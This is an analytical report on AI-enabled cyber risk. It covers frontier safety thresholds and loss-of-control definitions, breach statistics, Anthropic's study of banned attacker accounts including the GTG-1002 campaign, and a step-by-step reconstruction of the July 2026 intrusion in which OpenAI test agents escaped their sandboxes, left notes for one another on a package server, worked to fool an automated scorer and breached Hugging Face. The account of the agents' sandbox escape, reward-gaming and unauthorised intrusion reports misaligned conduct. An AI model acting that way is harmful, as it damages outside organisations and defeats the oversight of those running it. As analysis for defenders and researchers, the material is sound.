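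OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria, two of which affect whether attacks through ordinary weaknesses are covered. The danger must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same outcome with the tools of 2021. An old method can still qualify if AI makes it possible at a new scale, at a lower cost or for a less skilled attacker. The AI's ability to cause the harm must also be measurable. OpenAI places deceiving employees into giving access under "long-range autonomy", a research topic for which it has not yet set a threshold. An ability that is hard to test may therefore escape the strictest rules, however useful it is to an attacker.

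A model reaches Google's cyber threshold if it helps with "high impact cyber attacks" enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The help could be better phishing emails or zero-days. This wording treats the two kinds of route most evenly, but it is also the hardest to check, because someone has to estimate the expected harm.

Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions) and automated research. Anthropic covers cyberattacks separately in its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which has its own tiers. Someone who read only the better-known policy could wrongly conclude that Anthropic ignores cyberattacks.

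### Loss-of-control thresholds

Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI. In its newer framework, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by how well they work alone and avoid detection. A model in the top tier outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is escaping control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those about self-improvement.

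Google sets a lower threshold, which combines situational awareness (a model's ability to discover and use facts about its surroundings) with stealth (its ability to get around basic oversight). A model reaches this threshold when Google can no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. From then on, Google periodically assesses the danger, including from its own staff's use of the model.

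Unlike the other two definitions, Anthropic's requires that people rely heavily on the AI systems and that the systems have "extensive access to sensitive assets". The systems need only a "moderate capacity" for working towards goals on their own and for subterfuge. The feared harm is sabotage that permanently raises the chance of a later catastrophe. For example, an AI inside an AI company might tamper with the training of its successors.

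Under Anthropic's definition, a company could cross the threshold just by giving the model more permissions. That would not move the model up OpenAI's tiers, which describe abilities, although OpenAI does consider how people will use a model when it chooses safeguards. Anthropic's approach fits Karnofsky's and Christiano's scenarios better, because in both, institutions grant the access themselves. Anthropic also suggests ordinary remedies, such as dividing up access, reviewing code and monitoring what the AI does.

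### What a cyber test rewards

Companies test whether models have reached a threshold. A common cyber test is the capture-the-flag exercise, which human hackers also use for practice. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind a flaw in a program or server, and the model scores only if it finds the flag. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models' scores on one such exercise rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November.

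OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical cyber threshold. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While taking that test, Astra found and used two zero-days.

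Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox, the sealed area where untrusted code runs, and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

Both attacks start just after an ordinary step. The browser attack works when the browser opens a malicious file, so a real attacker would usually have to trick somebody into opening it. The other attack requires an account on the machine, which an attacker might get with a stolen password. None of the results in OpenAI's announcement concerns phishing, reused passwords or persistence (keeping access to a network after getting in).

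These gaps are understandable, because test designers have good reasons to choose tasks that are quick, cheap and easy to mark. A computer can check the flag from a capture-the-flag exercise in a moment. A realistic phishing test needs people to deceive, and a realistic test of reused passwords needs an organisation with years of bad password habits. To test persistence, somebody has to keep a network running for weeks with defenders looking for the intruder.

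A high score on a capability test is strong evidence that a model can do one difficult part of an attack, but a low score is much weaker evidence of safety, since a model that can't exploit a browser may still write excellent phishing emails. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

A large gain on a test may make little difference to a whole attack. Suppose an attack takes a criminal 100 hours: 10 for phishing, 70 for exploring the victim's network and 20 for writing an exploit. An AI that writes exploits ten times as fast cuts the total to 82 hours, making the whole attack only 1.2 times as fast. An AI that halves the time spent exploring cuts the total to 65 hours. This second AI would look much less impressive on an exploit-writing test, but it would help the criminal more. A tester who wants to know how much an AI helps attackers should therefore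 start with the step that takes attackers the most time.

If a criminal can't write an exploit, that missing skill stops the whole attack, and an AI that supplies it makes the attack possible. The biggest bottleneck depends on the attacker, so one test score can't measure the danger from all of them.

A model that is able to attack a system may also not be willing to. OpenAI placed tempting targets near the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its models were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. It then checked whether a model would attack those targets instead of solving its task. Without the usual safeguards, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach them in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, but it would be weaker evidence if Astra had recognised the trap.

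OpenAI often responded to these abilities with ordinary measures. After the Hugging Face intrusion and the first signs that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It cut risky programs off from the internet, removed shared services that might have flaws, and reduced standing privileges, meaning access that stays on when nobody needs it.

### From test scores to expected damage

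A threshold describes what a model can do, but the people who split a security budget need to know how much damage would follow. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate it for nine kinds of attack by people using AI. The nine include ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. For each, the researchers multiplied four factors:

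expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

They began with a baseline in which attackers use little or no AI, and took its numbers from threat reports, past cases and expert advice. To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue groups these methods under 14 tactics, including initial access and persistence, so the models can include steps that capability tests tend to miss.

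To estimate what AI would change, the researchers then used two existing tests: Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which draws on flaws that had earned rewards for the people who reported them. For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. The experts then discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. To produce more estimates, the researchers also had language models play the part of experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

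Each expert gave a range for every factor. A computer drew a random value from each range, multiplied the values together and repeated this many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure.

An invented example shows why all four factors matter. Suppose that 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5 per cent chance of success and $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 60, the attempts per group to 30, the chance of success to 6 per cent and the damage per success to $1.2 million, the expected damage rises to about $130 million a year. That is 2.6 times as much, although no factor grew by more than half. A test that measured only the chance of success would show a rise of one-fifth.

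Errors multiply in the same way. If all four estimates were twice as high as they should be, the result would be 16 times too high.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage. The damage rose much further when Murray and colleagues assumed an AI that could reliably solve every task in the two tests. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across all the models, and AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. AI helped most with initial access, execution (running the attacker's code) and impact (doing the damage). If that is right, AI helps considerably with getting in, the stage where ordinary defences are most familiar.

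Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and about the effects of more capable AI. The experts simulated by language models gave lower estimates of total risk, with less uncertainty. That lower uncertainty is not reassuring, because it may only reflect similarities in how the models reason.

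The tests are also only weakly connected to the rest of the calculation. Cybench and BountyBench measure work on software flaws, but the experts had to use them to judge every factor, including how many criminals would take part, which meant guessing how much an AI that is better at finding bugs would increase their number. Despite these problems, critics can challenge a particular number in a model of this kind much more easily than a threshold such as "severe harm".

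### Do the frameworks include such models?

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, think that companies should base their thresholds on risk models. A company would decide how much risk it accepts, then show that its safeguards keep the remaining risk below that level. The researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

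The assessment covers risk models under risk identification, where the median score was 16 per cent. A company that matched the best practice among its rivals on every point would have scored 47 per cent in that part. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers they had not already listed. The lack of such commitments matters for ordinary routes to catastrophe, because a gradual handover of decisions to AI does not fit easily into a list of weapons and cyberattacks.

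The low scores measure what companies promise in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Scoring also involves judgement. Both this assessment and the quantitative models came mainly from researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that wants AI companies to manage risk as older industries do. The assessment's criteria follow an earlier proposal by a SaferAI researcher. The assessment predates the 2026 versions of Google's and Anthropic's frameworks, but its criticism of vague wording still applies to Google's cyber threshold, which gives no figure for "severe scale".

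### Ordinary mistakes as a route to severe harm

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that an AI with bad goals would need both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to cause severe harm. Tests suggested that the model did not have both, so DeepMind concluded that it could not cause such harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend).

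Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining DeepMind's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds routes to harm that begin with human error or an unreliable model. For instance, people might use an AI under conditions it can't handle. An organisation might also rely on AI so much that its safety checks decay, and a later, more capable model could exploit that.

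The reviewers supported their argument with two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required only a trusted way to change an important system and a failure of the ordinary checks on it, and neither involved stealth.

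How much this weakens DeepMind's argument depends on what counts as severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage exceeds the reviewers' financial threshold of $1 billion, but the Knight Capital loss does not. DeepMind has elsewhere defined severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and could reasonably reply that neither accident was that bad. People also noticed both accidents almost at once. An AI trying to keep control for months would have to avoid being noticed and shut down, so stealth still matters at the last stage of a catastrophe, even if an AI could do billions of dollars of damage without it.

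## Reading the record of computer intrusions

Capability tests measure what an AI can do in a laboratory. To learn how intruders get into real institutions, people turn to breach statistics, which Murray and colleagues used for the baselines of their damage estimates. These statistics are easy to misread. For example, one report correctly gives two figures for the abuse of stolen credentials, 13 and 39 per cent.

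That report is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 breaches between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. Almost a hundred organisations supplied data, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data has definitely reached someone unauthorised. The count would therefore exclude an attack that blacked out a city without exposing any data, even though such an attack would matter more to a catastrophe scenario than most of the breaches included.

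### What the percentages count

Verizon found ransomware, which typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays, in 48 per cent of breaches. A hospital manager might conclude that the hospital has a 48 per cent chance of a ransomware attack. The risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns against this mistake in an appendix to the report. The 48 per cent applies only to organisations that have already suffered a breach, so the manager needs a second number:

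yearly chance of a ransomware breach = yearly chance of any breach × share of breaches with ransomware

If the hospital has a 5 per cent chance of a breach each year, and its breaches involve ransomware as often as the average, its annual chance of a ransomware breach is 2.4 per cent.

Third parties were involved in 48 per cent of breaches, up from 30 per cent a year earlier. A third party here is a supplier that holds the victim's data, connects to the victim's network, or made the software through which the intruder got in. In one campaign, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft, which makes an add-on for the customer database Salesforce. They used the tokens to take data that Salesloft's customers kept in Salesforce.

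The most widely reported figures describe how breaches begin. Intruders started by exploiting a software flaw in 31 per cent of cases, by phishing in 16 per cent, with stolen credentials in 13 per cent and by pretexting in 6 per cent. Phishing means sending a deceptive message and waiting for someone to act on it. Pretexting requires a live exchange, such as a phone call in which the attacker poses as a colleague who has lost a password. Verizon based these percentages on about 20,000 breaches, excluding those caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access.

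The 31 per cent for software flaws overlaps with the 48 per cent for third parties, so the two cannot be added. A breach caused by a company's failure to update its firewall can count in both figures, since another firm made the firewall.

Changes in categories also make it hard to compare years. The share of breaches that began with stolen credentials fell from 22 to 13 per cent, but Verizon had just added pretexting to its list of ways a breach can begin, and some cases that it would previously have counted as credential abuse moved there. Under the old list the figure would have been 16 per cent, so a third of the apparent fall came from relabelling.

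One type of breach can become more frequent even as its share of the record falls. Suppose a record contains 10,000 breaches one year and 20,000 the next. If the share that starts with stolen credentials drops from 22 to 16 per cent, the number of such breaches still rises from 2,200 to 3,200. But that rise might not mean that more breaches occurred, because a record can also grow by gaining contributors, as Verizon's did.

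### Why 13 and 39 per cent are both right

The 13 per cent is the share of breaches in which stolen credentials were the first step investigators could identify, while the 39 per cent is the share in which intruders abused credentials at any point. An intruder might exploit a flaw in a company's remote-access system, copy an administrator's password from the first computer they reach, and use it to log in to the payroll server. Such a breach would count only towards the 39 per cent.

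Of every 100 breaches, about 13 begin with stolen credentials and another 26 involve them later. The 13 per cent figure alone could make stolen credentials look like a minor problem, at a time when exploits were getting press attention.

The 13 per cent figure is the better guide to how many intruders a stronger login page might keep out. The 39 per cent figure is more relevant to measures that also work inside the network, such as least privilege and a second proof of identity for administrators. It is an upper limit on what those measures could have stopped, because some intruders would have found another way to continue.

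Verizon also found that among ransomware victims with a known credential leak during the year, half had one in the 95 days before criminals publicly named them as victims. This is weak evidence that leaked credentials lead to ransomware, because the median small organisation in the same data had seven leaks a year, or about one every 52 days. Such an organisation would probably have had a leak in the 95 days before any date chosen at random. Leaked credentials may well have caused many of the attacks all the same.

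### Known flaws and slow patching

The share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20 to 31 per cent in a year. Exploiting a flaw can be very simple. Once a working exploit is in circulation, an attacker may only have to run it against every organisation that has not installed the fix. The rise therefore does not by itself show that attacks are becoming more advanced.

Many organisations take a long time to do so. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the catalogued flaws on their own systems:

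| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed on every affected machine | 38% | 26% |
| Flaws not fixed on any machine | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to fix a flaw everywhere | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number of catalogued flaws per organisation | 11 | 16 |

A second dataset, with more than a billion records, counts each copy of a flaw separately. In 2025, organisations closed 65 per cent of copies within 28 days, even though the median flaw took 43 days to fix everywhere. The two measures differ because a few forgotten machines can keep a flaw open. A hospital that updates 199 of its 200 affected computers in the first week has closed 99.5 per cent of the copies, but an intruder may need only the one that remains.

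The worse results for 2025 may reflect a heavier workload rather than carelessness by security teams. A similar number of organisations had almost eight times as many copies to deal with as in 2022. Teams fixed 63.7 million copies before CISA listed the flaw, up from 48.9 million the year before, but the share fixed by then fell from 17 to 12 per cent because the total grew faster. In every year of the data, 60 to 70 per cent of copies were still open after a week. Verizon suspects that this is close to the limit of what organisations can manage with their current resources.

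Attackers also keep using old flaws. Of the 1,526 flaws in CISA's catalogue in February 2026, 991 had shown signs of exploitation in the previous 12 months. Attackers targeted nearly half of those 991 almost every day, and four-fifths of that group became public before 2024. These figures count flaws under attack, not successful break-ins, so they show that attackers still find old flaws worth trying, but not what share of breaches came from them.

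Verizon offers a rule of thumb, based on six years of observations, for teams that cannot fix every flaw. The chance that attackers will return to a flaw falls by about half once they have left it alone for 30 days. It halves again by 90 days and again by about nine months. A flaw that attackers used last week is therefore usually more urgent than one they last used a year ago.

The rule may fail against more capable attackers. Verizon explains the pattern by noting that attackers must write exploits and keep scanning the internet for targets, which they can do for only a limited number of flaws at once. An AI that did this work with little effort could keep thousands of old flaws in use. The flaws would still be ordinary weaknesses, but a defender who relied on the rule would leave open some that attackers were using.

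### Flaws exploited before a fix existed

Prompt patching does not protect against zero-days, which were far from rare in 2025. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 that attackers used that year, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. According to ITPro's *Organizations hit by 90 zero-day vulnerabilities last year* (2026), 43 of the 90 were in business products, the highest number so far. Verizon's review of the year cites an analysis in which attackers had used 29 per cent of known exploited flaws before the flaws became public.

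Mandiant is a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who runs Mandiant's consulting business, reports that attackers first exploited a flaw, on average, about seven days before its fix was released. He concludes that attackers now routinely strike before a fix exists.

The average time to exploitation can be negative even when most flaws have a fix before anyone exploits them. Suppose attackers start using one flaw 60 days before its fix, and three others 5, 10 and 17 days after theirs. The average is minus seven days. The 29 per cent figure suggests that a minority of very early attacks may also be pulling the actual average below zero.

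But a small number of flaws can account for a large number of breaches. According to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the three flaws that intruders used most often in Mandiant's cases were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Verizon reports that attackers exploited all three as zero-days. The Oracle campaign alone hit more than 100 organisations. Even if most exploited flaws are old, a large share of victims could have been breached through a new one.

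The published figures don't settle what share of the breaches that began with a flaw involved one with no fix at the time. Attackers usually keep using a zero-day after the fix comes out, and patching could have saved a victim who was hit a month later. The uncertainty matters a great deal for defence. If the share was 29 per cent, perfect patching could have blocked the first step in 22 per cent of all the breaches in Verizon's count (71 per cent of the 31 per cent that began with a flaw). If it was 80 per cent, perfect patching could have blocked only 6 per cent.

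The record of intrusions therefore gives some support to both sides of the argument about novel capabilities. Those who stress ordinary weaknesses are right that the rise in exploits doesn't prove new abilities, since the yearly count of zero-days has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021. But many victims would have been compromised even if they had installed every available update, which supports the worry about novel routes.

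The steady count is also out of date by late 2026. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) acknowledges that the data predate the latest AI models, and OpenAI's Astra has since found and used two zero-days in a single test. The 2025 count is a good baseline for measuring any later jump, but it is weak evidence that no jump will come.

### Why the cloud figures look so different

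Mandiant's figures come from its own investigations in 2025. They cover only cases in which it could identify how the intruder got in (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, 2026). Exploits account for almost the same share of these cases as they do in Verizon's figures. The share is far lower in break-ins to cloud services, where the victim's data or programs are on another company's computers.

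| First step | Verizon, 2026 report | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Deception in a live conversation | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| Phishing by message | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |

The categories do not match perfectly, because Mandiant counts only phone calls as conversations and only emails as phishing, while Verizon also includes text messages in both. According to SecurityWeek, another 17 per cent of cloud cases began with the compromise of a third party, and insiders accounted for 14 per cent.

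The most likely reason for the gap is the division of labour in the cloud. The provider maintains and patches much of the software, while the customer usually decides who may log in and what they may do. An intruder therefore has fewer unpatched programs to attack and more reason to target accounts. Verizon found that 37 per cent of organisations in one dataset had an administrator account without multi-factor authentication on a cloud service that rents out computing power.

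Particular criminals also affected the figures. SecurityWeek attributes much of the phone deception to two groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider. Kutscher describes attackers phoning an organisation's IT help desk to get around multi-factor authentication. They also collect long-lived tokens, which let them return without logging in again. The help desk is the weak point, and the remedy is a strict procedure for checking callers. If the police arrested a few members of these groups, the 23 per cent figure might drop sharply even if companies' defences stayed the same.

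An overall average can be wrong for almost every company. Suppose a quarter of Mandiant's cases were in the cloud. If exploits made up 32 per cent of all cases but only 6 per cent of cloud cases, they made up about 41 per cent of the rest. A company that runs its own servers should then plan for something close to 41 per cent, and a company that operates in the cloud should plan for 6 per cent.

In Mandiant's data, the first step in 10 per cent of all cases, and 30 per cent of ransomware cases, was "prior compromise". This means that somebody else had already broken in, but does not specify how. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes specialists who get in by simple means, such as malicious advertisements or fake browser updates, and pass their access on to a second group. The median time before the second group had access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to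 22 seconds in 2025, often because the first group installed the second group's software during the original break-in. A ransomware attack classified as "prior compromise" may therefore have begun with an employee clicking on a fake update.

No human defender can respond to an alert in 22 seconds, yet the criminals achieved that speed through better organisation and ordinary automation. Very fast attacks in a future record would therefore not be enough to show that an advanced AI was responsible.

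### What banned accounts reveal about AI-assisted attackers

Investigators often cannot tell after a break-in whether the attacker used AI. A phishing email, for example, looks much the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures". Kutscher's company spent over 500,000 hours on investigations that year, so this testimony is valuable, but it is better evidence about the victims' weaknesses than about the attackers' tools.

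AI companies can see how attackers use their models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse and matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods that Murray and colleagues also used. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

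Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Two-thirds used it to develop malicious software, and nearly as many used it to hide files or code from security programs. Only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement, or moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues think that range might, five years earlier, have suggested a well-funded and mature operation.

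They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and evasiveness, 35 for how much the model could contribute, and 30 for actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the increase.

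Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for all accounts. This gap partly reflects the scoring method, in which lateral movement is among the most heavily weighted activities. The weak correlation between the number of techniques an account used and its score is more informative. At 0.27, it means that the number of techniques explains about 7 per cent of the variation in scores.

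Verizon worked with Anthropic on 11 months of the same data, covering 793 attackers, so the two studies should not count as independent evidence. Verizon asked whether AI was helping attackers use rare methods. It measured each technique's rarity by the number of malicious programs and hacking tools that MITRE lists for it. The median technique that attackers sought help with had 55 such examples. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of the 9,897 observations involved a technique with one example or none.

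Verizon concludes that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already knew how to detect, but adds that this conclusion might be out of date by publication. The AWS case of the 600 firewalls fits Verizon's conclusion.

Using AI for an attack method does not always make the method more successful. Phishing made up 44 per cent of the AI-assisted techniques for initial access, yet its share of breaches stayed at 16 per cent. Verizon suggests that AI may help criminals who write poorly to match the usual standard of phishing messages, but not to exceed it. The steady share is only suggestive, though, because AI could have made phishing more successful while other attacks grew just as quickly.

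Some attackers also use AI tools that they find on the victim's computer. Kutscher describes QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program that looks for AI command-line tools on the machine and gives them ready-made instructions to search for configuration files. According to Mandiant, the attackers are after tokens for GitHub and NPM, two services that programmers use to share code. The attack depends on two ordinary weaknesses, credentials left in files and an AI tool that is allowed to read more than it needs to.

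### GTG-1002 and the limits of a catalogue

The finding about rare techniques cannot show that attackers did nothing new, because the analysis began by matching every action to an entry in ATT&CK, which lists only known techniques. Verizon makes this point and says that "rare" does not mean "novel" here.

An attack can also be new even if every technique in it is old. Suppose a human team uses ten techniques against one company over a week, and an AI system uses the same ten against 30 companies in an afternoon. An investigator at any one victim would record the same ten techniques in both cases, and that list would leave out the differences in speed, scale and autonomy.

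GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, but it used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more, so the number of techniques alone would not have identified GTG-1002 as the most dangerous attacker in the study.

Its importance lay in orchestration, the way it chose techniques and combined them. The group ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a computer set up for security testing, and connected it to hacking tools that it could operate by itself. Guru and colleagues describe how the AI worked its way into one victim's systems:

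1. It scanned the victim's internet-facing services and found a flaw in a public web server that let it pass commands through to the internal cloud network.
2. It collected login keys and tokens from inside the network, including some from a service for storing secrets.
3. It used these credentials to move to other systems, and changed its approach when it came across software it had not expected.
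4. It gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records.
5. A human directed the final download.

A threat modeller who coded these steps like a published scenario would find mostly ordinary weaknesses: a faulty server, credentials within an intruder's reach, and accounts with too much access. The AI's autonomy was new. In Verizon's terms, such a case might count as an exploited flaw at the first step and credential abuse later on, but neither label would show that an AI had done most of the work.

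Guru and colleagues want ATT&CK to include new categories for autonomous behaviour, such as an AI choosing its own targets or deciding where to go next, and Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE. Incident reports could also record the time between steps, how many victims were under attack at once, and how many decisions a human made. With those details, an analyst could notice attackers becoming more capable even if they kept exploiting the same weaknesses.

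## Classifying each step of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Most incident reports leave out details that would reveal a more capable attacker, such as how many decisions a human made. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is an exception, because both Hugging Face and OpenAI published reconstructions from their logs. OpenAI's AI agents had carried out the attack during a test, though no human had told them to attack anyone.

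### From a stuck agent to a message board

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a target program to get each flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the most its models could do. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran on its own network.

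The trouble started in training on 8 May, when, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but left a file on the server. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note there asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given many runs the same login. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

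According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent experimental model on 11 June. The model could benefit from messages left by earlier ones. On 26 June, agents found a zero-day in Artifactory and made themselves administrators, and on 4 July their traffic overloaded the server. Staff discovered the break-in the next day. They rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared login from new runs, blocked the flaw and restarted the tests on 7 July.

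Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC, and by the end of 8 July they had two new message boards. Researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later studied the busier one. They counted about 1,200 agents on it between 8 and 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

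### Why the agents chose Hugging Face

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would check how they got the flag, so they did not simply submit it. Agents that had already seen a flag called themselves "poisoned". They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, for example by replacing the target program with an easier one or altering the records of their own actions. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

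The agents attacked Hugging Face, which was not running the test, because they hoped to find clues about the scorer in other test runs stored there. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the flags alone would have earned full marks. A threat model that starts by listing who might want to harm the institution would probably have missed these agents.

Hugging Face had earlier given a different motive in its technical timeline, which describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues' account of the motive is probably better because they could read the agents' reasoning as well, while Hugging Face was working only from records of what the agents did. Some agents did also look for solutions.

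### Five days in July

On 9 July the agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had put online, and used it as their base outside OpenAI. The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board.

Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal some of its files, including credentials. That afternoon another agent used a second flaw to run commands on a worker, one of the machines that process users' datasets. In under 13 hours the agents went from that worker to administrator access across several clusters, or groups of machines that run as a unit. They eventually ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

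The damage to customers was small. Hugging Face reported that the agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the tests. It found no tampering with public models or datasets.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. Fortune (2026) reported that most of them failed. Failure matters less to an attacker that can keep trying:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)

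Suppose each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of opening a way forward. Someone who gives up after 200 attempts has an 18 per cent chance of success, while a group that makes 5,000 has a more than 99 per cent chance. The real advantage is smaller, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, a thousand agents may exploit a weakness that is too obscure for a human attacker to bother with.

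Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the attacker had taken any of its data. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and reported them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion, which helped both companies realise they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, gave more details at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as the METR and Redwood investigation.

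### The steps, one by one

For each step, the table lists the weakness and the attacker's ability separately. It includes people's decisions as steps. The last column gives a judgement about what would have happened if only that step had been missing.

| Date | Step | Weakness | Ability needed | Would removing it have broken the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents leave notes for one another on the package server | Ordinary: a login shared by many runs | Within human experience | Perhaps, since later agents trained while the notes were there |
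| 26 June | Agents become administrators of the server | Previously unknown flaw, plus the shared login | Within human experience | No, OpenAI closed this route before the attack |
| 27 June | Staff advise that the test need not stop | Ordinary: poor escalation | None | Only if the pause had led to a thorough fix |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests | Ordinary: an incomplete repair | None | Yes, the attack came from runs that started afterwards |
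| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server | Previously unknown flaws | Within human experience | Yes, unless they had found another way out |
| 8–13 July | About 1,200 agents share work on a new message board | Ordinary: a server that did not separate its users | Beyond human experience | Perhaps, and it would at least have slowed the attack |
| 9 July | Agents take over an outside application | Ordinary: no login required | Within human experience | Probably not |
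| 10 July | Agents find 14 user credentials | Ordinary: credentials left in public | Within human experience | Only if other leaked credentials had gone too |
| 11 July | Crafted datasets expose files and run commands | Previously unknown flaws of a familiar kind | Within human experience | Probably |
| 11–12 July | Agents go from one worker to administrator access | Ordinary: excess access | Within human experience | Probably, at the first worker |
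| 11–13 July | The intrusion continues through the weekend | Ordinary: slow alerts | None | No, but a faster response would have limited the damage |

The mark for coordination is the most debatable. Armies and companies coordinate far more people, but hundreds of strangers don't normally find one another and mount a joint intrusion within three days. The zero-days are within human experience, but they were a large part of the attack. In an earlier post, Willison (2026) noted that the release notes for Artifactory's patched version credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws.

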